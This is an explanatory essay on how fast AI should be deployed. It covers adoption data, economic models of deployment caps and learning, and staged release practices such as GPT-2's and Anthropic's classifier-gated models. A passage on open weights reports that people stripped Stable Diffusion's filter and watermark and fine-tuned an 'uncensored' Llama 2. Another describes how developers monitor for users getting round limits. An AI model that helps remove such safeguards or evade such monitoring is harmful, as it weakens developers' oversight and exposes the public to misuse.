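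The figures for individual workers have the advantage of being based on a consistent question. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the share of workers using generative AI for their job at 33% in the third quarter of 2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Use is spread across most occupations but is still limited within most tasks. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that AI use reaches half of the people who perform a task in fewer than 3% of job tasks. Tasks with no reported use include driving trucks and presenting menus to customers.

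So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations and their staff absorb AI much more slowly than companies release it. Firms at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt it. Businesses surveyed in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed. Their forecasts had become accurate by late 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% of businesses reported using AI.

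It is less clear that the process will take decades. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of working hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in a year, an increase of about a third. At that growth rate, the share would reach 10% in a little over five years, but it would take more than fourteen if it rose by the same half a percentage point each year. A single year of data is not enough to tell which path it will follow. Hours saved are also a poor measure of displacement, because a survey of employed people leaves out anyone who has lost their job to the technology and not found another.

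An average adoption rate can also hide large differences between occupations. The Equitable Growth article puts adoption at 85% among information security analysts and 5% among animal caretakers. One occupation could change within two years even if the national economy absorbed AI gradually, and its workers would then face something like the backlog in the hypothetical example.

Rules cause some of the slowness. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of about 17%, although a common measure based on their tasks predicts 61%. The researchers point to the sensitive records in such occupations, and for similar tasks they mention privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that regulators enforce many of the limits on dangerous uses, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. A government therefore cannot cite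 slow diffusion as a reason to scrap the rules that help to cause it. Slow diffusion also does little to prevent misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm.

### Early choices become hard to reverse

When a technology is deployed quickly, more people have also committed to it by the time its first faults are found. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with medical records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, information that comes too late for a useful warning.

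Suppose it takes a year of ordinary use to discover such a fault. If five hospitals a month install the tool, 60 will have to remove it. At 50 a month, 600 will, and more of them will have rearranged their wards around its warnings. Economists have formal models of this trade-off between waiting to learn and acting at once.

The history of electricity adds another reason for caution. Factory owners experimented for decades before they discovered that electric motors worked best in a different kind of building. An owner who had built a new factory around the old arrangement in the early years would have had to pay for another. Firms that reorganize around one year's AI tools may likewise find their work badly arranged for the next year's.

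Choices about rights can also become hard to reverse. In April 2025 the Brazilian government and the company DrumWave launched dWallet, a digital wallet through which citizens can sell their personal data to companies. Poggiali (2025), in *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, points out that Brazil had some of the strongest data protection in the world and made it a constitutional right in 2022. By June 2025 Brazil's Congress was considering a bill that would reorganise the law around selling data. If many people come to depend on that income, a later government will find it hard to restore data protection as a right, and it cannot recover data that companies have already bought. Poggiali thinks social media followed a similar course, and that governments have been trying unsuccessfully to catch up ever since.

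Waiting can also cause lock-in. A hospital that turns down a new tool keeps its present methods, which have their own faults, and its staff grow more attached to them each year. Nobody would have found the flaw in the sepsis tool if no hospital had used it. Slower deployment reduces lock-in only when some organisations go ahead and others can learn from them before deciding.

### Those who move first can gain at others' expense

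Some people can adopt a new technology as soon as it appears, while others need years. The first firm to automate can cut prices and take customers from its rivals. Employees of those rivals may lose their jobs before their employers work out how to respond. In high-speed trading, some of the profit from reacting a millisecond earlier comes directly from slower traders.

Large companies are adopting AI first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of surveyed firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

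These figures show which companies are adopting AI first, but not which are benefiting from it. Allen points out that a company with thousands of employees is more likely to have at least one person using AI, even if it makes little difference to the business. He also cites other studies finding that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users too. AI might help a two-person company compete with a large one.

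The division between owners and workers is clearer. Beraja and Zorzi note that the richest 10% of American households own almost all household-held shares in American companies. When a firm automates quickly, the profits go largely to these households, while people with few savings lose income. Workers who start using generative AI early may also gain a lasting advantage. According to the Equitable Growth article, people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and the researchers think learning from experience explains much of the difference between workers. Someone who starts two years late may have to catch up with colleagues who are still improving.

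Slowing everyone equally would do little to reduce the first movers' advantage, because they would keep their lead. A government could instead hold back the leaders or help others catch up. Helping others catch up spreads the technology faster, so concern about first movers can be a reason to speed up deployment.

Rules that slow deployment can also favour firms already in a market. New York City capped its taxi licences, called medallions, in 1937, and by 2014 a medallion was worth more than a million dollars. The cap enriched people who had acquired medallions early and made cabs scarcer for passengers. Then Uber and its competitors put tens of thousands of cars on the streets within a few years. Medallion prices collapsed, ruining many drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy one near the peak. Gradually issuing more medallions would probably have been better for both drivers and passengers.

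### Democratic deliberation takes time

In January 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its staff to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. A legislature can hardly hold a hearing in that time, let alone pass a law. An electoral commission is even more constrained, because it cannot postpone an election whenever a new tool for making false videos appears.

Poggiali argues for a slower, democratic pace. She wrote her essay, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for the launch of an advisory group on AI that includes electoral authorities from Argentina, Indonesia, Kenya, Taiwan and Ukraine. In her view, powerful people use speed to avoid the bodies that would hold them to account, and democrats can use "strategic slowness" to make sure they consult the people affected. Consultation has value here even when it doesn't improve the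 result. People may reasonably object when a company and a minister rearrange their working lives without asking them, even if the change later makes them richer.

Poggiali's main historical example is the World Wide Web Consortium, founded in 1994, which brought companies and engineers together to agree on open technical standards. She credits it with helping to keep the internet open. But it did this while the web was growing rapidly, so the example supports a slightly different conclusion from hers. It is good evidence that people can deliberate about a technology while it spreads, but rather weak evidence that they must slow it down first.

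Governments can also make deliberation faster. *The 30-Day problem*, a short essay by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, suggests, among other things, standing expert bodies that decide technical questions within limits set by elected representatives. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses into risk categories in advance, so lawmakers do not have to debate every product. Such arrangements work best for questions that legislators can foresee. A wholly unexpected use would still require a public argument, and there is no obvious way to finish that in a month.

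Pope Francis treated the pace of change as a moral question in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical, or letter of Catholic teaching, on the environment. He used the word "rapidification" for the growing speed of life and work, warned that constant change does not necessarily serve the common good, and wrote that "we do need to slow down". He also held that giving money to the poor should be a temporary measure, since people need a dignified life through work. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

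In Beraja and Zorzi's economic model, a large enough payment makes a displaced worker exactly as well off as a slower rollout would. If Francis is right that work itself is part of a dignified life, no payment fully replaces it, and the case for slowing displacement is stronger than the model implies. People who do not share that view of work have less reason to favor a slower rollout, as do people whose jobs are dangerous or degrading.

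### The cost of delay

The most general objection to slowing deployment is that people go without the benefits of a useful technology for as long as the delay lasts. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a three-year delay leads to 30,000 deaths that it would have prevented. Many people died for this reason during the decade in which nobody seriously tried to make a drug from penicillin, although no rule caused that delay. Delay also costs income. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours, that is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use it. A one-year delay would therefore lose slightly more than one working week per worker.

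Losses from delay are easy to overlook. A worker who loses a job to a machine usually knows it, while a patient seldom learns that a delayed product would have cured them. A government that responds only to visible victims will therefore tend to slow deployment too much, although commercial pressure often favors faster deployment.

The harm from delay depends on what the technology does. In the invented example, the machines took over work that people were already doing, so society lost little by waiting. Beraja and Zorzi's economy is similar. Consumption there rises by only 5.3% in the first forty years of automation, which helps explain why slowing down is worthwhile. By contrast, an AI system that designed a cure for a common disease would do something nobody could do before, and each month of delay would leave people ill who could have been cured.

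### Matching speed to the capacity to adjust

The arguments above support deploying a technology no faster than the people and institutions it affects can adjust, unless the benefits of going faster are large enough to justify the damage. Slowing deployment below that speed loses benefits without helping anyone adjust. The right speed also differs between uses. A hospital might reasonably adopt AI for scheduling within months but take years to adopt AI that decides on treatment, even if both run on the same model.

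Matching the pace of deployment to society's capacity to adapt is difficult because nobody knows that capacity in advance. Beraja and Zorzi could draw on decades of wage data, which a government facing a new technology does not have. The government could instead track signs of strain, such as how long displaced workers take to find jobs or how many known software flaws remain unrepaired, and adjust the pace as those signs change. That requires regular measurement and someone with the authority to act on it. A fixed timetable is simpler, but it will probably be too fast for some occupations and needlessly slow for others.

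A government can also compensate the people who lose from automation instead of slowing it. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that it would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $19,000, in present value, to match the benefit of their tax. The total would be roughly $1.1 trillion, about forty times the present value of the federal programme that supports American workers displaced by foreign trade, at its 2022 budget. A government unwilling to spend that much may find it cheaper to slow automation down, but doing so would lower the incomes of other workers and the next generation.

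## Formal models of how fast to deploy

A government can match the pace of deployment to people's capacity to adjust only if it knows what they will have to adjust to. People may not yet know whether a new technology is dangerous, and deploying it slowly is partly a way to find out. Since 2023 several economists have built models of this problem, and their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate deployment everywhere. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful and whether they can withdraw it once they know.

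### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, all of which use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to stop using AI models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

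An imaginary planner decides which sectors should switch, and she wants the most output for society after subtracting any damage. She starts with an estimate of the probability that there will be a disaster, μ, and revises it as time passes. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year. As long as nothing has gone wrong, her belief changes each year by

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

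The minus sign means that the planner's probability that a disaster is coming falls as time passes without one. If λ is 0.1, a disaster that is coming takes ten years to arrive on average, and a planner who starts at 10% will be down to 5% after about seven and a half years without a disaster. She learns by waiting, whether or not anybody uses the technology.

The other symbols describe what a sector gains and risks by switching. The values belong to an invented example.

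| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| QO, QN | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in each technology's quality | 1% and 3% |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of QN | Varies by sector |
| μ | Probability that there will be a disaster | 10% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a coming disaster arrives | 0.1 |
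| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | 5% |

A sector that switches to the new technology gains αQN − QO, or 0.2, a year. Each year it also faces a chance of μ × λ × η, or 0.5%, that a disaster strikes and it gets stuck with that technology. Switching is worthwhile if the yearly gain is larger than 0.5% of the loss from getting stuck, so the planner will tolerate a loss of up to 40.

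A stuck sector loses the output it would have had by going back to the old technology. That output starts at 1 a year and grows at 1%, so at a 5% discount rate it is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01), or 25. The sector also does more damage than it produces in output. This excess is (δ − 1) × 1.2 in the first year and grows at 3%, so at the same discount rate it is worth 60 × (δ − 1). The planner can tolerate a total loss of 40. The lost output accounts for 25, which leaves 15 for the excess damage, so the sector should switch only if δ is below 1.25.

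Acemoglu and Lensman call this cutoff the damage threshold, L. In general,

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − QO/QN)/(μλη) − (QO/QN)/(ρ − gO)

If δ is spread evenly between 1 and 5 across sectors, a threshold of 1.25 lets about 6% of them switch. When the planner's estimate of the probability of a disaster falls to 5%, she will tolerate a loss of 80 instead of 40. If the quality gap stays the same, the threshold L rises to about 1.92 and 23% of sectors switch. Adoption is therefore gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

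### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, while its present lead over the old one stays the same, the threshold falls to 1.125 and only about 3% of sectors should switch. The planner can still enjoy most of the later improvements if she switches later, and by waiting a year she gives up only the 0.2 she would have gained that year. But damage in a stuck sector grows along with the technology, so the total value of the excess damage rises from 50 times its first-year amount to 100 times.

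Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over time, which is a reason to adopt it sooner. The paper's example includes both effects. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and the initial probability of disaster is 20%, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

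Under the threshold formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology in about year 9 and the slower-growing one in about year 18. From about year 22, however, the faster-growing technology should be in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one, because the planner is so wary of using it where a disaster would be worst.

This result holds only if the damage is both large and proportional to the technology's capability. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also rerun the example with damage that stays fixed as the technology improves. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth speeds it up further. They think the dangers of AI mostly grow with capability, since a model that writes better can also write better disinformation. That is convincing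 for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less obvious for a leak of medical records, which could be just as bad with a mediocre model.

Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one invented example, a disaster would cost society 3 times QN each year but cost the firm only 1.2 times QN. With the values in the table of symbols, the threshold starts at 1.25, above the firm's 1.2, so the firm will adopt at once. It should wait until the threshold reaches 3, which takes about eight years without a disaster. Social media companies might be in this position, since disinformation can harm democracy while earning them money. A yearly tax equal to the expected harm that the firm ignores can correct its incentive. In the example, the tax is 0.54, far more than the 0.2 the firm gains by switching.

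A government would need a different tax for each sector, and it may not know enough to set each one. A single tax delays everyone but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, so the firms that bear the least damage themselves still go first, even if they are the most dangerous to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can do better than leaving firms alone. The sandbox lets the less dangerous sectors adopt freely but forbids use in the most dangerous ones until a set date.

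### Learning by deploying

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the planner becomes steadily more confident for 9 or 18 years while no sector uses the technology. That makes sense if scientists can find the harm in a laboratory, or if other countries are using the technology and reporting what happens, but it makes little sense if the harm comes from millions of people using it. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about an early draft, raised this objection, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that people may learn from early adoption.

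Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model in which deployment is the only way to learn whether a technology is harmful. In the first period, a planner deploys a share x of the technology, from none to all of it. Full deployment brings a benefit b in each period, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner thinks the technology is harmful with probability μ, and she counts second-period results at a fraction β of their value. If it is harmful, her chance of finding out after the first period is x, so deploying to 60% of users gives her a 60% chance.

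Suppose that b is 1, d is 3, μ is 0.3 and β is 0.9. In each period, full deployment has an expected value of b − μd, or 0.1. If the planner sees no harm in the first period, she deploys fully in the second. If she discovers harm and can withdraw the technology, she does so and avoids a net loss of d − b. Her expected total is

x(b − μd) + β[(b − μd) + μ(d − b)x]

which comes to 0.1x + 0.09 + 0.54x. Every term is either fixed or grows with x, so she should deploy everywhere at once. Wide deployment is profitable on average, and it is also the best available test.

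If she cannot withdraw the technology, discovering harm helps only with the share she has not yet deployed, 1 − x. Her expected total becomes

x(b − μd) + β[(b − μd) + μ(d − b)x(1 − x)]

or 0.1x + 0.09 + 0.54x(1 − x). The last term is small if she deploys very little, because she will probably miss the harm, and also if she deploys nearly everything, because she will have little left to protect. The total is highest where its slope, 0.1 + 0.54(1 − 2x), is zero. That gives x = 0.593, so she should deploy to about 59% in the first period. The general solution, kept between zero and one, is

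x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

This applies if the planner is willing to move to full deployment after seeing no harm. The propositions in Gans's January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors, so the figures in the table come directly from the two expected totals.

| Probability of harm | Best first-period deployment with no learning | Learning, and deployment is reversible | Learning, and deployment is irreversible |
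|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | None | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | None | 100% | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

At a probability of 35%, the planner expects to lose by deploying in the first period, but she deploys anyway because the information is worth the loss. She would do this at any probability up to about 49% if she could undo the deployment. If she can't, the limit is about 37%, where the best share to deploy drops abruptly from about 41% to zero. With a much smaller share she would probably miss any harm, so even if she saw none, she would still be too worried to expand the deployment.

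*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, concludes that "there is no reason to delay" when people can learn only from real use. That conclusion is too strong, because at a 30% probability of harm, irreversibility cuts the best first-period deployment from 100% to 59%, even though the planner learns only by deploying.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that detection rises in step with deployment. If deploying to a fifth of users were instead enough to reveal any harm for certain, the best first-period share in the irreversible case would fall from 59% to 20%, and the expected total would rise from 0.28 to 0.54. A trial that finds faults early therefore makes slower deployment better as well as safer. But a small trial will still miss harms that depend on scale, such as the congestion from ride-hailing.

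Gans calls learning about a technology outside real use "lab learning", and thinks it works well where the laboratory resembles the real setting. Regulators already rely on it for drugs and building materials. It works poorly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but it could later give them personal tuition. A regulator who watched only the early stage might keep a useful tool out of schools.

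Preparation can also change the best speed. If better cybersecurity or social insurance cut the damage in the example from 3 to 2, full deployment in the first period would be best even if nobody could reverse it. Gans also recommends funding alternative designs, because a regulator who discovers a serious fault in the dominant one needs something to switch to. Collingridge similarly argued for keeping several technical options open.

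Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model together cover four situations. For each, the table compares the best deployment speed with the speed the same planner would choose if she couldn't learn anything.

| | Deployment can be undone | Deployment cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| People discover harm only through use | Deploy sooner and more widely | Hold back if benefits look likely to exceed harm; otherwise, perhaps deploy to some users as a test |
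| People discover harm through time or laboratory tests | No change | Hold back if benefits look likely to exceed harm; otherwise no change |

### Adaptive speed limits

People learn about the effects of many technologies both by using them and by waiting. A drug's rarest side effects may appear only after millions of people have taken it for ten years. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning. Unlike Gans, they also consider that the firm running the technology may know more than the regulator and care less about harm.

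In each period t, the firm chooses a level ℓₜ, which measures how far it has scaled up the technology. The firm can never lower this level. The technology is either beneficial (θ = 1) or harmful (θ = 0). Society's payoff, v(θ, ℓ), is zero when the level is zero. It rises with the level if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is harmful.

The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing function that curves upward. In practice, the firm takes an outsized share of the gains, escapes part of the losses, or both. The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger and discount the future at the same rate. As the level rises and time passes, the firm learns everything the regulator learns and possibly more.

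The regulator first works out what level of deployment she would choose in each period if she ran the technology herself with only her own information. She revises these levels as she learns. An *adaptive speed limit* uses them as caps on the firm's deployment. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty if it exceeds it.

Suppose a regulator would allow 100 delivery drones in the first year and, in the second, 1,000 if the safety record was good or still 100 if it was not. Those numbers become the caps. If the firm's engineers find a fault the regulator doesn't know about, the firm can stop at 40. If they fix it and the next cap is 1,000, the firm can go straight to 1,000. The rule limits the total number of drones at each date, not how quickly the firm adds them, so a firm that goes slowly keeps its unused allowance.

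Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule *robust* if it makes society's lowest expected payoff as high as possible, given what the regulator does not know. A "learning-robust" rule does this when the firm might learn in any way. A "dually-robust" rule does it when the firm's preferences may also take any form the model allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is robust in both senses (Theorem 1).

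The proof has two halves. The first shows that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology herself, because no rule can do better if the firm knows nothing that she doesn't. The second shows that the speed limit always delivers at least as much. If the firm goes right up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have learned something worrying or want to keep its options open. Suppose the firm gets all of the benefits and bears half of the harm. If half of the expected harm is enough to make the firm hold back, all of it would make society hold back too. Most of the proof shows that this still holds over many periods, when waiting has value for both sides.

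A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has reason to replace it later. This means that, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change the rule may expand, or hold back, just to influence the next one. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only dually-robust rule that is also time-consistent (Theorem 2). Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, a rule might reward the firm for getting close to the cap, and the regulator would want to remove that reward because it encourages the firm to expand even when it has private reasons to stop.

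In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm. New laws, safety research or a vaccine might make a harmful technology beneficial. The rate at which this happens may fall as the technology's level rises, since harm is harder to repair at large scale. The regulator allows for such repairs when she works out her preferred path, and both theorems still hold. But if nobody does the safety research or passes the laws, the rate of repair is zero and learning is again the only reason to wait.

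*Too fast to adjust* (2026) shows that a slower pace can be best even when there is nothing to learn. Compared with adopting a technology instantly, spreading adoption over time gives up some of the gains but avoids some of the costs of displacing people faster than they can adjust. For each slower speed, one can divide the costs avoided by the gains forgone per unit of the technology's productivity advantage. Some slower speed beats instant adoption if the productivity advantage is below the highest of these ratios, and none does if it is above.

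### Taxes or caps

Acemoglu and Lensman can rely on taxes because everyone in their model has the same information. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), lets the firm learn privately and shows that society's loss under a constant-rate tax can then have no upper limit. In the worst case, each further step without a disaster makes the firm just hopeful enough to pay the tax and continue, long after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. When the harm comes, it is enormous because the technology has reached such a large scale, an outcome that a hard cap prevents.

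Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also find that taxes are not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot tell what each of them expects. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it on a limited scale. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a public release or order the system withdrawn. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society.

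Under a cap, a firm with good private evidence that its technology is safe still has to wait until the regulator is convinced, and people go without the benefits in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge rules by the worst case, so their theorems do not count this loss. Someone who thought many firms had such evidence might reasonably prefer a looser rule with a weaker guarantee.

### How well the assumptions fit

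All three models assume that the planner or regulator can measure the scale of a technology. This is easy for drones, which can be counted, but harder for AI. A million people asking a chatbot for recipes may matter less than a thousand companies letting the same model move money. A cap on the number of users would not account for this difference, and a cap on computing power would not account for improvements in software. A regulator could set separate caps for different uses, as Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox does for sectors, but the theorems about speed limits cover only a single scale.

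The scale in *Technology Speed Limits* can represent development as well as deployment. The 2024 model is mainly about research and treats knowledge as the irreversible part, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. These models therefore support a limit on whichever step is hard to undo and might do harm, and they give no special reason to leave research unrestricted. That step comes some way into deployment for a chatbot that its developer can switch off, but at publication for a model whose weights the developer publishes.

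An adaptive speed limit protects society against what the firm might know or want, but its caps depend on the regulator's own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. A regulator who starts out far too optimistic will set the caps too high, even though her rule still counts as robust under the theorems. Experience may also mislead her. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner becomes more confident with each safe year, although the technology keeps changing. Ten safe years with weak AI models are not strong evidence about much more capable ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is more flexible because it lets what the regulator learns at a higher level change how she interprets earlier results.

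Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the planner is neutral about risk, so she treats a 1% chance of losing everything as equivalent to a certain loss of 1%. Most people would pay a good deal to avoid the gamble, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that attitudes to risk matter greatly when the danger is extinction. Their model requires the discount rate to exceed the new technology's growth rate, since otherwise the future benefits would be infinite. The model therefore cannot cover the explosive growth that some economists think AI could bring.

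Koh and Sanguanmoo think the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight. More powerful models have not caused significant harm, they write, and building them has taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about learning by doing, but a limit can be right when a regulator sets it and still look unnecessary later, just as insurance does after a year without a fire. By their own account, the limit should be judged on what people knew in 2023.

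Enforcement is perfect in the model because the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite. In practice, a firm that expects to gain more than the fine will ignore the cap. A firm can also conceal internal deployment, so inspectors need access to its computers and records. Marginal Revolution warns that a central regulator could make a technology riskier by pushing its development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the caps should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

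The model also has only one firm. With several, the regulator would have to cap their total deployment and divide it among them. The guarantee might still hold, but society would probably lose some of the benefit of the firms' private knowledge, because a firm that finds a worrying fault has less reason to hold back if a competitor will take its customers.

A rival country weakens the case for a cap more seriously, as Marginal Revolution also points out, especially if the rival's safety procedures are less reliable. The home regulator can control only part of the technology's total scale, and harms such as cyberattacks cross borders. But a rival that deploys first also tests the technology first. If the results become public, a country that waited can learn from them at little risk to itself, provided the harm stays mostly in the rival country.

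## How staged release of AI models works

AI developers already slow the deployment of some models voluntarily, without the kind of regulatory cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. They let a small group use a new model, watch what happens, and then admit more people or permit more uses. As in Gans's model, they learn from use before most people are exposed to any harm. A restricted start can also give everyone else time to prepare, which is valuable even if the developer learns nothing.

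### Running a release in steps

The developer first chooses who gets access, and the right choice depends on what the first stage is for. Varied users are best for finding faults because they will try things the developer's testers did not, but a stage meant to help defenders prepare needs the people with the most to repair, who may behave quite differently from the general public. When Anthropic widened access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in June 2026, it picked organisations whose software many others rely on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

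Next the developer limits how the model can be used. It can cap each customer's usage, withhold tools such as internet access, or block certain requests. It often blocks requests with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for misuse and stop the main model from answering when they detect it.

The developer then watches for signs of trouble, such as users getting round the limits. It should decide in advance which signs would halt the expansion, because a company that has already announced a launch date will find it easy to explain away an awkward result. To do that, it needs a list of what could go wrong, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The developer also needs records of how people use the model. Since June 2026 Anthropic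 has kept all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

After comparing the results with those signs, the developer widens access, narrows it or waits. It usually makes this decision itself, though in 2026 OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request.

The developer must remain able to withdraw the model throughout the release. A switch on its own servers is technically enough, but the developer will hesitate to use it if customers' work would stop. Anthropic partly solved this problem for Claude Fable 5, the public model that followed Mythos Preview. When a classifier blocks Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic can therefore remove a dangerous ability without cutting customers off, which keeps what Collingridge called the control cost low.

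### From internal use to open weights

Irene Solaiman, a researcher who had worked on release policy at OpenAI, described six levels of release, from most closed to most open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At the first level, only the developer's staff can use the model. The second is gradual release, the third is a hosted service that people use through a website, and the fourth is an interface through which customers' software can send requests. At the fifth, anyone can download the model, and at the sixth, the developer also publishes the training data and code. More open levels allow more outside research and scrutiny but give the developer less control over misuse.

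Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for the middle of this range. *Structured access* means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them a copy. Shevlane distinguishes controls on what people do with the model, such as refusing to help with fraud, from controls that stop them from altering or reproducing it. The first kind depends on the second, because someone who can alter the model can remove the refusals.

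People have repeatedly removed safeguards from models with open weights. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, reports that researchers quickly disabled the content filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and removed the watermark that marked its images as AI-generated. Someone made an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 with only 19 hours of additional training, then posted it online. A developer that expands access from its staff to users of a hosted service, or from a hundred customers to a million, can later reverse that step, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

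It is reasonable to demand far more evidence before publishing a model's weights than before any earlier step. If a developer misjudges whether a thousand customers will misuse a hosted model, it can still limit the harm, provided it is monitoring them and can act within hours.

### GPT-2, the first test case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued any text it was given, sometimes for several convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, measured by number of *parameters*, or weights, and published only the smallest at first.

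| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI published the weights at each step, so it could not reverse any release. If one had a bad result, OpenAI could only hold back the next model size.

Between steps, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave the larger versions to outside research groups. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misuse, but that there was no strong evidence of anyone carrying it out. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for several ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the largest version an average credibility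 score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself.

The credibility scores were probably the most useful finding for the final decision. If the 774-million-parameter version had caused little trouble in three months and the full model was only slightly more persuasive, releasing the full model added little risk. A developer that had released the full model in February could not have made this comparison.

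Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making its work impossible to reproduce. Others suspected a publicity stunt, and people associated the phrase "too dangerous to release" with GPT-2 for years. The complaint about reproducibility was fair, since academics outside the partner groups could not study the model OpenAI was warning about.

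In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the restriction largely pointless by publishing their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. A comparable model was therefore free to download about six months into OpenAI's almost nine-month schedule.

Nothing terrible followed the staged release of GPT-2, but that is only weak evidence for or against staging. GPT-2 wrote too erratically to be of much use to a propagandist, so releasing all four sizes on the first day would probably have done little harm too. The release did establish the practice of publishing in steps and reporting on each.

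### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

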